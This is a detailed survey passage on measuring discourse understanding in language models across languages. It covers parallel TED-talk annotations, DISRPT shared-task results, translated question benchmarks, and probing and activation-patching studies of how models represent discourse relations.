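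Zeyrek, Mendes and Kurfalı (2018), in *Multilingual Extension of PDTB-Style Annotation*, built the TED Multilingual Discourse Bank from six English talks on subjects such as prosthetic limbs and sustainable investment. Volunteers translated the transcripts, and experts checked the translations. The team chose talks that were well translated and didn't depend heavily on images. The first release covered English, German, Polish, European Portuguese, Russian and Turkish, and Lithuanian was added later.

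Builders of parallel corpora often annotate one language and use a program to copy the labels to the others. Zeyrek and colleagues avoided this because the English labels could have influenced those in the other languages. Their annotators worked on each language independently, following the PDTB guidelines, and discussed consistency only after finishing a text.

The counts below come from *Linking discourse-level information and the induction of bilingual discourse connective lexicons* (Özer, Kurfalı and colleagues, 2022). "Other" covers alternative phrases such as "this is why", links between entities, and neighbouring sentences with no relation. Totals are the sums of the three columns.

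| Language | Explicit | Implicit | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 289 | 254 | 173 | 716 |
| German | 240 | 214 | 106 | 560 |
| Lithuanian | 377 | 315 | 129 | 821 |
| Polish | 217 | 201 | 158 | 576 |
| Portuguese | 269 | 311 | 100 | 680 |
| Russian | 237 | 221 | 107 | 565 |
| Turkish | 315 | 264 | 181 | 760 |

The Lithuanian annotators marked almost 50% more relations than the German annotator did in the same six talks. This difference comes partly from the languages and the translators, but also partly from the annotators. The Turkish total rose from 658 in the first release to 760 later, although the talks were the same.

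Translation changes individual relations as well. One speaker said "we take the Hubble Space Telescope and we turn it around", and the Turkish translator joined the two verbs with a suffix and left out "it". Özer and colleagues matched relations across languages, partly by hand and partly with a program. They found a counterpart in the other language for an average of 487 English relations, about two-thirds of the total. Only 72% of these kept their type, and 16% of the explicit English relations became implicit.

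The broad meaning was more stable, with about 87% of relations keeping the same top-level category. This figure may be slightly high because the program gave priority to matching relations with the same meaning. Many of the lost connectives were probably "and", since most of the relations that became implicit were the kind that "and" signals. *Multiple Discourse Relations in English TED Talks and their Translation* (Zeyrek, 2024) likewise found that translators sometimes omit "and" where a second relation also links the two statements.

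To measure consistency, Zeyrek, Mendes and Kurfalı had the main English, Portuguese and Turkish annotators redo 20–23% of their work after eight to ten months. For the broad meaning of a relation, their new labels matched the old ones with an F1 of 0.92 in English, 0.74 in Portuguese and 0.71 in Turkish. Li and Carenini list kappa values for these talks, but those values are the F1 scores for relation type from the same test, so they measure one person's consistency over time, not agreement between two people. Zeyrek and colleagues point out that translation can introduce ambiguity, which may have made the Portuguese and Turkish versions harder to label.

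### Five systems on the same talks

The DISRPT 2025 organisers used the English, Portuguese and Turkish versions. They put four talks in the test set and two in the development set, and supplied no training set. The test sets contain 351 English, 364 Portuguese and 363 Turkish relations. These come from the same talks but are not the same relations in each language, because annotators worked independently.

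The table gives the accuracies that Braud and colleagues published. The last two columns compare English with Turkish on the talks and on each language's main PDTB-style corpus (the Penn Discourse Treebank and the Turkish Discourse Bank).

| System | English | Portuguese | Turkish | English lead over Turkish, talks | English lead over Turkish, main corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeDisCo | 69.0 | 70.3 | 58.7 | 10.3 | 14.9 |
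| HITS | 65.0 | 65.1 | 59.5 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| DiscReT | 61.5 | 65.7 | 60.9 | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| CLaC | 61.5 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 1.5 | 14.4 |
| SeCoRel | 57.8 | 61.8 | 57.0 | 0.8 | 14.1 |

The gap between English and Turkish is smaller on the talks than on the main corpora for every system, and for three of them it almost disappears. Matching the content probably explains part of this, and the lack of a training set for the talks may explain another part. On the main corpora, the systems had learned the annotators' habits from about 16 times as many English relations as Turkish ones. They had no training examples from the talks in any language.

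With about 360 relations per language, a difference of less than 7 points could easily be due to chance. Only DeDisCo's gap with Turkish is larger, and the true uncertainty is greater because all the relations come from four talks. The Portuguese results are therefore evidence against a large English advantage, but they don't show that Portuguese is easier.

Inconsistent labels may have lowered the Turkish scores, but they can't explain the pattern alone. The Portuguese annotator was almost as inconsistent as the Turkish one, and all five systems still did at least as well in Portuguese as in English.

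The systems differ by 11 points in English but by less than 4 in Turkish, and DeDisCo's advantage over the others disappears on the Turkish talks. DeDisCo had the highest score of the five on the Turkish Discourse Bank, so a simple lack of Turkish in its underlying model is unlikely to be the reason. Its performance in Turkish may depend more on training on examples from the same corpus.

Results for finding connectives in these talks vary even more. The three systems that attempted it had F1 scores of 78% to 79% in English and 79% to 84% in Portuguese. In Turkish, HITS scored 86%, the team behind DiscReT 67% and SeCoRel 49%. Although the talks and labels were the same, HITS scored 9 points higher in Turkish than in English, while SeCoRel scored 30 points lower. The two weaker systems mostly missed connectives that the annotators had marked. Part of the reason may be that some Turkish connectives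 are suffixes rather than separate words, as in the Hubble example.

### An English and German coreference corpus

For coreference, the nearest equivalent is ParCorFull, a parallel corpus of English and German that includes news and TED talks. According to *Analysing Coreference in Transformer Outputs* (2019), it has about 160,700 words and punctuation marks, with 14,900 mentions in 4,700 groups. The public CorefUD collection contains a much smaller portion of it, 19 documents in each language.

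| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 543 | 543 |
| Words | 10,798 | 10,602 |
| Entities | 188 | 243 |
| Mentions | 835 | 896 |

The German version has 29% more entities than the English one but only 7% more mentions. This difference could come from two annotators disagreeing about whether a later phrase refers to the same thing, or from a translator choosing a pronoun or repeating a noun. The counts aren't fixed even for one language, since the same English texts had only 718 mentions in the version that Žabokrtský and colleagues used in 2022.

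The competition's organisers dropped the English and German parts of ParCorFull, two small corpora, because their scores were unstable. CorefUD test sets usually contain about a tenth of a corpus's text. A tenth of ParCorFull would be roughly 1,100 words and fewer than 100 mentions in each language, so a few mistakes about one person could change the score by several points. Without ParCorFull, the competition has no parallel pair that includes English.

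A larger comparison might be possible with PCEDT, a parallel corpus of English news and Czech translations. The Czech side has over a million words and is already in CorefUD, but the English side isn't in the public collection. If the organisers added it with compatible annotations, they could compare systems on thousands of matched documents.

### The same short questions in 12 languages

Researchers can match content more closely by translating individual questions. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 short scenarios, each followed by a yes/no question. One scenario is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary," and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy.

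Linguists translated the English questions into their native languages, changing words where a direct translation would have been ungrammatical. For example, the Russian version uses "was saved" instead of "was helped". The team tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 in 40 separate runs per language, asking each question three times per run. They also gave the questions to 40 native speakers of each language, which provides the human baseline that the discourse benchmarks lack outside English.

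The table gives accuracy in percent, as estimated by the team's statistical model, with languages in order of the models' average.

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Russian | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| German | 94 | 87 | 82 | 88 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| Dutch | 95 | 77 | 89 | 85 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
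| **English** | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Arabic | 95 | 77 | 79 | 74 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

No model did best in English. GPT-4o scored higher in Spanish, Catalan, Italian, Chinese and German than in English, and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in seven languages. People outscored the models in every language, though the difference was not statistically significant for GPT-4o in Spanish or DeepSeek-V3 in Italian.

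The average gap again depends on the model. GPT-4o's English score is 0.6 points above its average in the other 11 languages, Grok-3's is 8.5 points above and DeepSeek-V3's is 4.4 points below. Without Greek and Japanese, English would trail the average of the remaining languages by 3 points for GPT-4o and by 9 for DeepSeek-V3.

People scored slightly higher on the Japanese questions (98) than on the English ones (94), so bad translations probably don't explain the models' low Japanese scores. GPT-4o scored 82 in English and 59 in Japanese, a gap of 23 points. Subtracting the human gap of −4 points gives an excess gap of 27 points.

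Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 answered repeated Japanese questions more consistently than people did, which suggests that their scores near 50% on yes/no questions did not come from random guessing. The models may have misread certain Japanese constructions in the same way every time, or given the same answer to nearly every question. Separate scores for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" would help distinguish these explanations.

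Moskvina and colleagues found that models did better in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish. They suggest that the way models split text into tokens, the short pieces they process, may favour Romance languages. They attribute the low Greek and Japanese scores to non-Latin scripts and limited training data. Limited data is a better explanation for Greek than for Japanese, which has far more speakers than Catalan and a great deal of text online. The statistical tests also make these explanations look more certain than they are, because the analysis used thousands of answers but only 12 languages, including three closely related ones (Spanish, Italian and Catalan).

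These questions only approximate a test of discourse understanding, because a model has to keep track of who did what to whom over just one or two sentences. They deliberately use names throughout to keep pronoun resolution out of the test, so a model could answer every question correctly and still lose track of who "she" refers to in a long story.

### School reading tests and long documents

*mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) uses longer texts from PISA, an international test of 15-year-old students. It has 14 reading questions and 11 mathematics questions, all with official translations in 43 languages. Some of the reading questions come close to testing discourse understanding. In one, the reader has to decide which posts in an online forum are relevant to a question about giving aspirin to a chicken.

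At high reasoning effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 96.6% across 43 languages and scored 100% in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 95.7% and scored 96.8% in English. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 76.8% in English, about 2 points below its average. On the reading questions alone, the Claude models averaged 98.0% and GPT-5.1 averaged 95.0% across all effort levels.

Such high scores leave little room for a gap. One question is worth 4 points, so a single badly translated item can put a language near the bottom. The results don't show the Romance advantage that Moskvina and colleagues found. At high effort, Spanish is tied with Greek and Bulgarian as GPT-5.1's weakest language, at 90.4%, and Italian is below average for both models. Greek is low again, with Claude's lowest score, 88.0%. Japanese is above average for both models, at 99.2% and 96.8%. The change could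 be due to the different questions or to the use of two newer models that reason before answering.

Moskvina and colleagues report that English also trailed Romance languages, Polish and Russian in overall scores on ONERULER, Kim and colleagues' test of long-document tasks in 26 languages. This comparison is complicated because some languages need more tokens than others to express the same content. When Kim and colleagues held the amount of information constant instead of the number of tokens, English fell further behind and Slavic languages overtook Romance ones.

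A model can often find a fact in a long document by matching a few words, without understanding the rest. Questions that require combining several facts come closer to testing whether a model follows the discourse. On such questions in MLRBench, one model did much worse in languages with little training data.

### The language of the prompt

DiscoTrack and BeDiscovER use English prompt instructions throughout, so a model has to work in two languages when it reads a Turkish passage but only one when it reads an English passage. This could lower the Turkish score, or raise it if the model follows English instructions more reliably than Turkish ones.

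To measure the effect of instruction language, researchers would have to test every text twice, once with instructions in English and once with instructions in the local language. Neither discourse benchmark does this. Moskvina and colleagues' translated questions don't isolate the effect either, because the scenario and the question changed language together.

A model also doesn't always reason in the language of the prompt. Sapenov and Savelka found that Claude worked through some Kazakh questions partly in Russian and sometimes switched languages within one answer. They noticed this because one of them reads both languages, and similar switches elsewhere could easily go unnoticed.

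Translating the material into English can change a model's accuracy considerably. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), two models judged claims using correct evidence, in the source language and in machine translation. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Source language | Llama, source | Llama, translated into English | Qwen, source | Qwen, translated into English |
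|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 17.9 | 50.5 | 34.2 | 42.6 |
| Greek | 24.7 | 64.2 | 46.8 | 51.1 |

This is the clearest English advantage among the matched comparisons, at least for Llama. Even after translation, Llama's accuracy on the Romanian material remained well below its 80% on English material. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to context lost in translation.

Llama's 17.9% is lower than random guessing would give with five or fewer possible verdicts, so weak comprehension was probably not its only problem in Romanian. It may have used the wrong answer format or strongly favoured one verdict. The much smaller gains for Qwen suggest that the size of the effect depends on the model. Fact-checking requires relating a claim to its evidence, but a wrong verdict doesn't show whether the model misunderstood that relation.

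### Translated or native questions

Researchers disagree about whether to translate tests or have native speakers write new ones. Those who favor translation argue that it keeps the content the same across languages. Zeyrek, Mendes and Kurfalı make a similar argument for parallel corpora. They note that separate projects use different texts and different versions of the PDTB scheme, which makes it hard to compare languages across projects.

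Sapenov and Savelka provide evidence that translation quality need not be a serious problem. When they replaced the official PISA translations with Google Translate output, average accuracy rose slightly, from 92.3% to 92.8% for Claude and from 89.5% to 90.1% for GPT. However, the experiment compares two kinds of translation and includes no questions written by native speakers for the purpose. PISA's developers also check in advance that their questions will translate well. A test of discourse relations would be more sensitive to translation, because a translator can preserve every fact in a passage and still remove the connective that the question is about.

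Supporters of questions written originally in each language argue that translated tests measure how well a model handles English ideas in other languages. Scale, an AI data and evaluation company, had native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese write more than 1,000 questions for its MultiNRC benchmark. The questions include wordplay, which often can't be translated, and problems that depend on local culture. The best of 14 models answered 49% correctly.

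Native speakers then translated some of the questions into English. Models did substantially better on the translated mathematics problems but hardly any better on the translated questions about culture. The models apparently lacked the cultural knowledge in both languages, so testing in English would have revealed the same weakness, but only if the test had included such questions.

MultiNRC's low scores and the gain in mathematics should be interpreted with some caution because the benchmark includes only questions that at least three of five leading models had answered incorrectly. Some of those failures were probably due to chance, so scores would tend to rise on any new version of the questions, even one in the same language. Testing the models on a paraphrase in the original language would show how much of the gain came from using English.

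A discourse test translated from English may carry over English habits, such as stating pronouns that a Spanish writer would omit, and so make the text unnaturally easy to follow. Texts by native writers contain the zero mentions and connectives that readers normally encounter, but their content differs between languages.

Researchers could separate the two effects by translating in both directions. Suppose they write half the passages in English and half in Turkish, then translate each half into the other language. Let $g_E$ be the English gap on passages first written in English and $g_T$ the gap on those first written in Turkish. If translation lowers scores equally in both directions, then:

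$$\text{language effect} = \frac{g_E + g_T}{2} \qquad \text{translation effect} = \frac{g_E - g_T}{2}$$

If a model scored 9 points higher in English than in Turkish on passages written in English, but only 1 point higher on passages written in Turkish, the language effect would be 5 points and the translation effect 4. A study that used only passages written in English would attribute all 9 points to weakness in Turkish. The TED Multilingual Discourse Bank has this limitation because all six talks were originally in English.

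## What models' internal representations show

Even when the content is matched across languages, a model can still answer wrongly because it misinterprets the question or the labels. Some researchers therefore ignore the answers and study the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Activations contain a good deal of information about discourse relations in most of the 13 languages tested, even in a model that does very badly when prompted. Only experiments in English have shown that models also use this information.

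### How probing works

The usual method is probing, which has four steps:

1. Freeze a language model, so that its parameters no longer change.
2. Give it a document and record its activations for two stretches of text, such as "The door would not open" and "because the lock had rusted".
3. Train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the annotators' label from those activations.
4. Test the probe on relations that it hasn't seen.

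A probe can succeed where prompting fails because, like a trained system, it learns the annotators' habits. Probing also doesn't require the model to follow instructions or answer in a fixed format. Finally, the model may hold information in its middle layers that never reaches its output.

A high probe score doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. If the activations record which words are present, a probe can learn that "because" usually goes with a cause, even if the model never connects the cause with its effect. A powerful probe can also learn much of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations.

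### Probing 23 models

In the largest multilingual study, *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) probed 23 openly available models on 224,281 relations from an earlier edition of DISRPT. The relations span 26 datasets from 23 corpora in four annotation frameworks, and 53.5% are English.

The datasets had no common labels at the time, so the team grouped the original labels into 17 of its own. These differ from the labels DISRPT adopted later. For example, the team merged concession and contrast into "adversative" but gave similarity a separate label, "comparison".

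The probes read attention scores. As a model processes a word, each of its attention heads scores the earlier words according to how much it will draw on them. For every head, Eichin and colleagues kept the highest score within the first text unit, the highest within the second, and the highest between the two. For head *h* in layer *l*, the score between units is:

$$c_{l,h} = \max_{i \in \text{unit 2},\ j \in \text{unit 1}} A^{(l,h)}_{i,j}$$

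Here $A_{i,j}$ is the score that the head gives to word *j* while processing word *i*. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers for each pair of units. The probe uses one hidden layer of size 512 to predict a label from these numbers.

The probe did best on Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model from Cohere, with an average accuracy of 58.2% across the datasets. It reached 53.7% with only the scores between units and still reached 45.5% with only the scores inside each unit, although these gave it no direct information about how the model connected the two units. It may have relied on connectives, which are often inside one of the units, or on clues to the type of text. Probing a model with random parameters would show how much such clues contribute, but the team reports no such test.

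### Model size and multilingual training

For comparison, the team trained DisCoDisCo, the relation classifier that won the 2021 DISRPT competition. A single version trained on all the datasets averaged 47.9%, and 14 of the 23 probes beat it. Versions trained separately on each dataset averaged 65.7%, higher than any probe.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
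| Aya-23 | 35 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72.7 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14.7 | 54.5 |
| Aya-Expanse | 8.0 | 53.8 |
| Phi-4 | 14.7 | 51.6 |
| EMMA-500 | 6.7 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 |
| BLOOM | 7.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 42.0 |

The probe's accuracy generally rises with model size, perhaps partly because larger models have more attention heads, which give it more inputs. But Aya-23 beat models with twice as many parameters.

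Eichin and colleagues also credit multilingual training for higher scores, noting that Phi-4, whose developers list only English as a supported language, scores lower than the equally large Qwen2.5. The scores by dataset support this only weakly. Qwen2.5 leads by 3.2 points on the non-English datasets, but also by 2.1 points on the English ones. Unless multilingual training helps with English too, it accounts for only about 1 point of the difference. BLOOM, which was designed to be multilingual, did worse than most models.

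### Results by language

The next table shows Aya-23-35B's results with three sets of training data for the probe. The last column gives results for the separately trained versions of DisCoDisCo.

| Test language | Probe trained on English | Probe trained on the test language | Probe trained on all languages | DisCoDisCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 22.4 | 86.6 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Portuguese | 48.2 | 61.4 | 64.7 | 70.1 |
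| Chinese | 39.6 | 60.6 | 62.6 | 71.7 |
| Spanish | 49.0 | 53.7 | 61.3 | 63.5 |
| **English** | 58.5 | 58.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
| Russian | 44.7 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 64.6 |
| Turkish | 37.3 | 46.9 | 53.8 | 61.0 |
| Italian | 16.4 | 47.1 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| French | 45.3 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 56.2 |
| Persian | 38.7 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 52.7 |
| German | 28.5 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| Dutch | 31.6 | 39.6 | 41.3 | 56.6 |
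| Basque | 24.8 | 39.9 | 39.3 | 62.4 |

The probe trained on all languages scores 60.2% in English and an average of 54.9% in the other 12, a gap of 5.3 points. Without Thai, where almost every relation has a connective, the gap would be 7.9 points.

Basque, Dutch and German have the lowest scores, but probably for different reasons. DisCoDisCo does nearly as badly as the probe in German, so the German corpus or its labels may be hard to predict. In Basque, DisCoDisCo scores 23 points higher than the probe, by far the largest difference in the table. DisCoDisCo's separate versions used encoders chosen for each language, while Aya-23's developers don't list Basque among the languages it supports.

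EMMA-500, which lists Basque among its languages, has the highest Basque score of the models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. It beats Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points in Basque but by only about 1 point on average. This is fairly good evidence that some models really do represent Basque discourse poorly. Aya-23 supports Dutch, yet Dutch has the second-largest difference, at 15 points, so missing language support can't be the whole explanation.

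Training the probe on all languages helped in most cases, but DisCoDisCo lost 17.8 points when a single model covered everything. The encoder also changed, so the loss doesn't show that joint training is harmful. Pujol and colleagues kept the encoder the same and found that joint training was better.

### Transfer between languages and frameworks

A probe trained only on English relations scored between 45% and 49% in Spanish, Portuguese and French, so some of what it learned from Aya-23's representations of English applies to other languages. It scored below 25% in Basque, Thai and Italian. Always answering "elaboration", the most common label, would be correct for about 27% of the test relations overall.

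Eichin and colleagues conclude that the models generalise across frameworks as well as languages, but they never trained a probe on one framework and tested it on another. Several languages have data in only one framework, which allows a rough check. Each row below is a probe trained on one language, and each column is a test language.

| Trained on | Italian (PDTB) | Thai (PDTB) | Turkish (PDTB) | Spanish (RST) | Russian (RST) | French (SDRT) |
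|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 47.1 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.6 |
| Thai | 25.2 | 86.6 | 35.9 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 20.5 |
| Turkish | 24.6 | 35.5 | 46.9 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Spanish | 7.2 | 19.6 | 15.1 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.2 |
| Russian | 16.7 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 40.2 |
| French | 7.5 | 17.4 | 15.7 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 49.0 |

The Spanish probe scores 36.7% in Russian but only 7.2% in Italian, a much closer relative of Spanish. The Italian probe does better in Turkish and Thai than in Spanish or French. Annotation seems to matter more than how closely the languages are related, although the Italian corpus also differs because it consists of conversations.

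The new labels may add to the problem. A simple "and" link between equal statements becomes "structuring" in most RST corpora but "topic-change" in PDTB corpora. A probe trained on Spanish RST data would therefore mislabel many relations in Italian PDTB data, even if the model represented them the same way in both languages.

Transfer scores can also mislead if the probe doesn't work in the language it was trained on. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports results for subject–verb agreement probes in 17 languages. Transfer was weaker between languages that differed more in grammar, but the Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic probes did no better than guessing in their own languages, so they had nothing to transfer. The Italian discourse probe doesn't have this problem, since it scores 47.1% in Italian.

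### Relations and layers

In the published confusion matrix, which counts every combination of correct and predicted label, the all-languages probe identified 91% of attributions but only 47% of causes, 24% of explanations and 17% of comparisons. It did worst on topic adjustments, such as interruptions and corrections, identifying 3 out of 40. It labelled 47% of comparisons "adversative", and Eichin and colleagues found that some of the original datasets don't distinguish similarities from differences. The matrix combines all 13 languages, so it can't show whether causes are harder to detect in Basque than in English.

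The team also trained probes on one layer of Aya-23 at a time. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15 of 40. In later layers it fell by almost half for Turkish and Thai, but much less for the Indo-European groups. The team interprets this as a sign that the middle layers represent discourse most similarly across languages.

The information may still be present in a late layer where accuracy is low, because attention scores show where a model draws information from, and once it has combined the two units it may not need to draw on them again.

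### An earlier study of ten languages

In *Probing of pretrained multilingual models on the knowledge of discourse*, Godunova and Voloshina (2024) tested four older models in ten languages, including Armenian, Bulgarian and Latin. They generated seven tasks automatically from grammatically annotated corpora. In most tasks, a probe has to detect whether sentences have been reordered or whether one has been inserted from another text. In the seventh, it predicts the connective that opens a sentence. No task requires a relation label, which avoids disagreements between frameworks but also means that a change of topic may reveal the answer.

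Godunova and Voloshina conclude that the models do about equally well in languages with a lot of available text and languages with little. The scores are too erratic to support this. For Turkish connectives, one model has an accuracy of 99.9% and the other three about 5% to 6%. The first model scores 2.6% in Armenian. Gaps this large seem more likely to come from errors or very small test sets than from real differences.

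### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses information, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its output changes. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, did this with pairs of prompts such as "Bob is hungry, so" and "Bob is hungry, but". The model chooses between "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed". In activation patching, researchers copy part of the activations from the "so" run into the "but" run. If the model then switches to "he goes to the canteen", that part influences its choice.

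A circuit is a set of connections inside the model that together produce a behaviour. Miao and Kan measured how much of the original behaviour a circuit restores:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta_{\text{full}}}$$

Δ is the model's score for the canteen visit minus its score for the closed canteen. The numerator is Δ in the "but" run with the circuit's activations copied in, and the denominator is Δ in the normal "so" run. In GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, about 200 connections (0.2% of the total) restored around 90% of the behaviour. A known circuit for a different task, working out which of two people received something, levelled off at about 50%.

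Circuits found with PDTB relations also worked on RST and SDRT data, though less well on the SDRT data, which came from game chat. One failure involved the line "think clay is in abundance this game", in which the player left out "I". Such omissions are rare in English news, so testing these circuits in languages that drop pronouns would be useful.

Miao and Kan first trained GPT-2 on the task, and the training may have created or strengthened the circuits. The prompt always supplies the connective, so the results don't show how a model infers a relation that the writer left implicit.

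*For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) combined probes with patching in two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, without further training. The models had to complete sentences such as "She breaks rules, so she was ___ to join the team" with "able" or "unable". Changing "so" to "yet" reverses the correct answer, and so does changing "breaks" to "did not break", so a model can't rely on the connective alone.

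In Llama, probes could predict the answer almost perfectly from some early attention heads. Patching the activations at "so" or "yet" in the early to middle layers changed the answer, so the model was using information at those words. Patching at the end of the prompt began to reverse the answer only around layer 15 of 32, and later layers mostly carried the answer forward. The test set had just 30 sentences and two relations.

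*When Context Misleads* (2026) examines "again" and "too", words that require something earlier in the text. Switching off 25 attention heads in GPT-2 medium changed how predictable most versions of the "again" passages were to the model, and also affected the "too" passages. All three of these studies use only English.

Similar experiments are feasible in several languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) used probes and interventions to study negation in four languages, and the probes transferred well between most of them. For discourse relations, researchers could copy activations from an English "so" sentence into a Turkish "but" sentence. If the model's answer about the Turkish sentence changed to fit "so", the model would be using at least partly the same representation in both languages.

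### When a probe and a prompt disagree

Aya-Expanse 8B is the only model in both Eichin's study and DiscoTrack. In Eichin's study, its probe averages 57.5% on the seven English datasets. DiscoTrack prompted the same model to choose among DISRPT's 17 labels, and it got 5.4% of the English relations right without examples, slightly below chance, and 21.2% with examples. The comparison is rough because the questions and labels differ, but poor knowledge of other languages can't explain a difference this large in English.

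Unfamiliar labels and instructions are a likely cause, but they may not be the only one. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes also outperformed prompting with examples at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, a task whose only labels are "yes" and "no".

Researchers could separate these causes from a lack of understanding by giving one model the same passages in English and Turkish and varying only the task. One version would use the 17 labels. Another would first teach the labels with solved examples in English. A third would ask a plain question, such as whether the rust caused the door to stick, with instructions in each language. Turk and colleagues used part of this design with Claude Opus 4.0, giving it four examples in the language of the text in one test and four English examples in another.

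| Result in Turkish | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Low with labels, but as high as English with plain questions | The model doesn't know how annotators use the labels |
| Low with English instructions, but high with Turkish ones | The instructions cause the errors |
| Low in every version, although Turkish readers do well and the model does well in English | The model understands the Turkish text less well |
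| Low in every version, but a probe trained only on English scores well | The model has relevant information but doesn't use it in its answers |

Training the probe only on English would prevent it from learning the Turkish annotators' habits. Patching could then test whether the model uses the activations that the probe reads for the task. If changing them has no effect on the model's answers, it probably doesn't.
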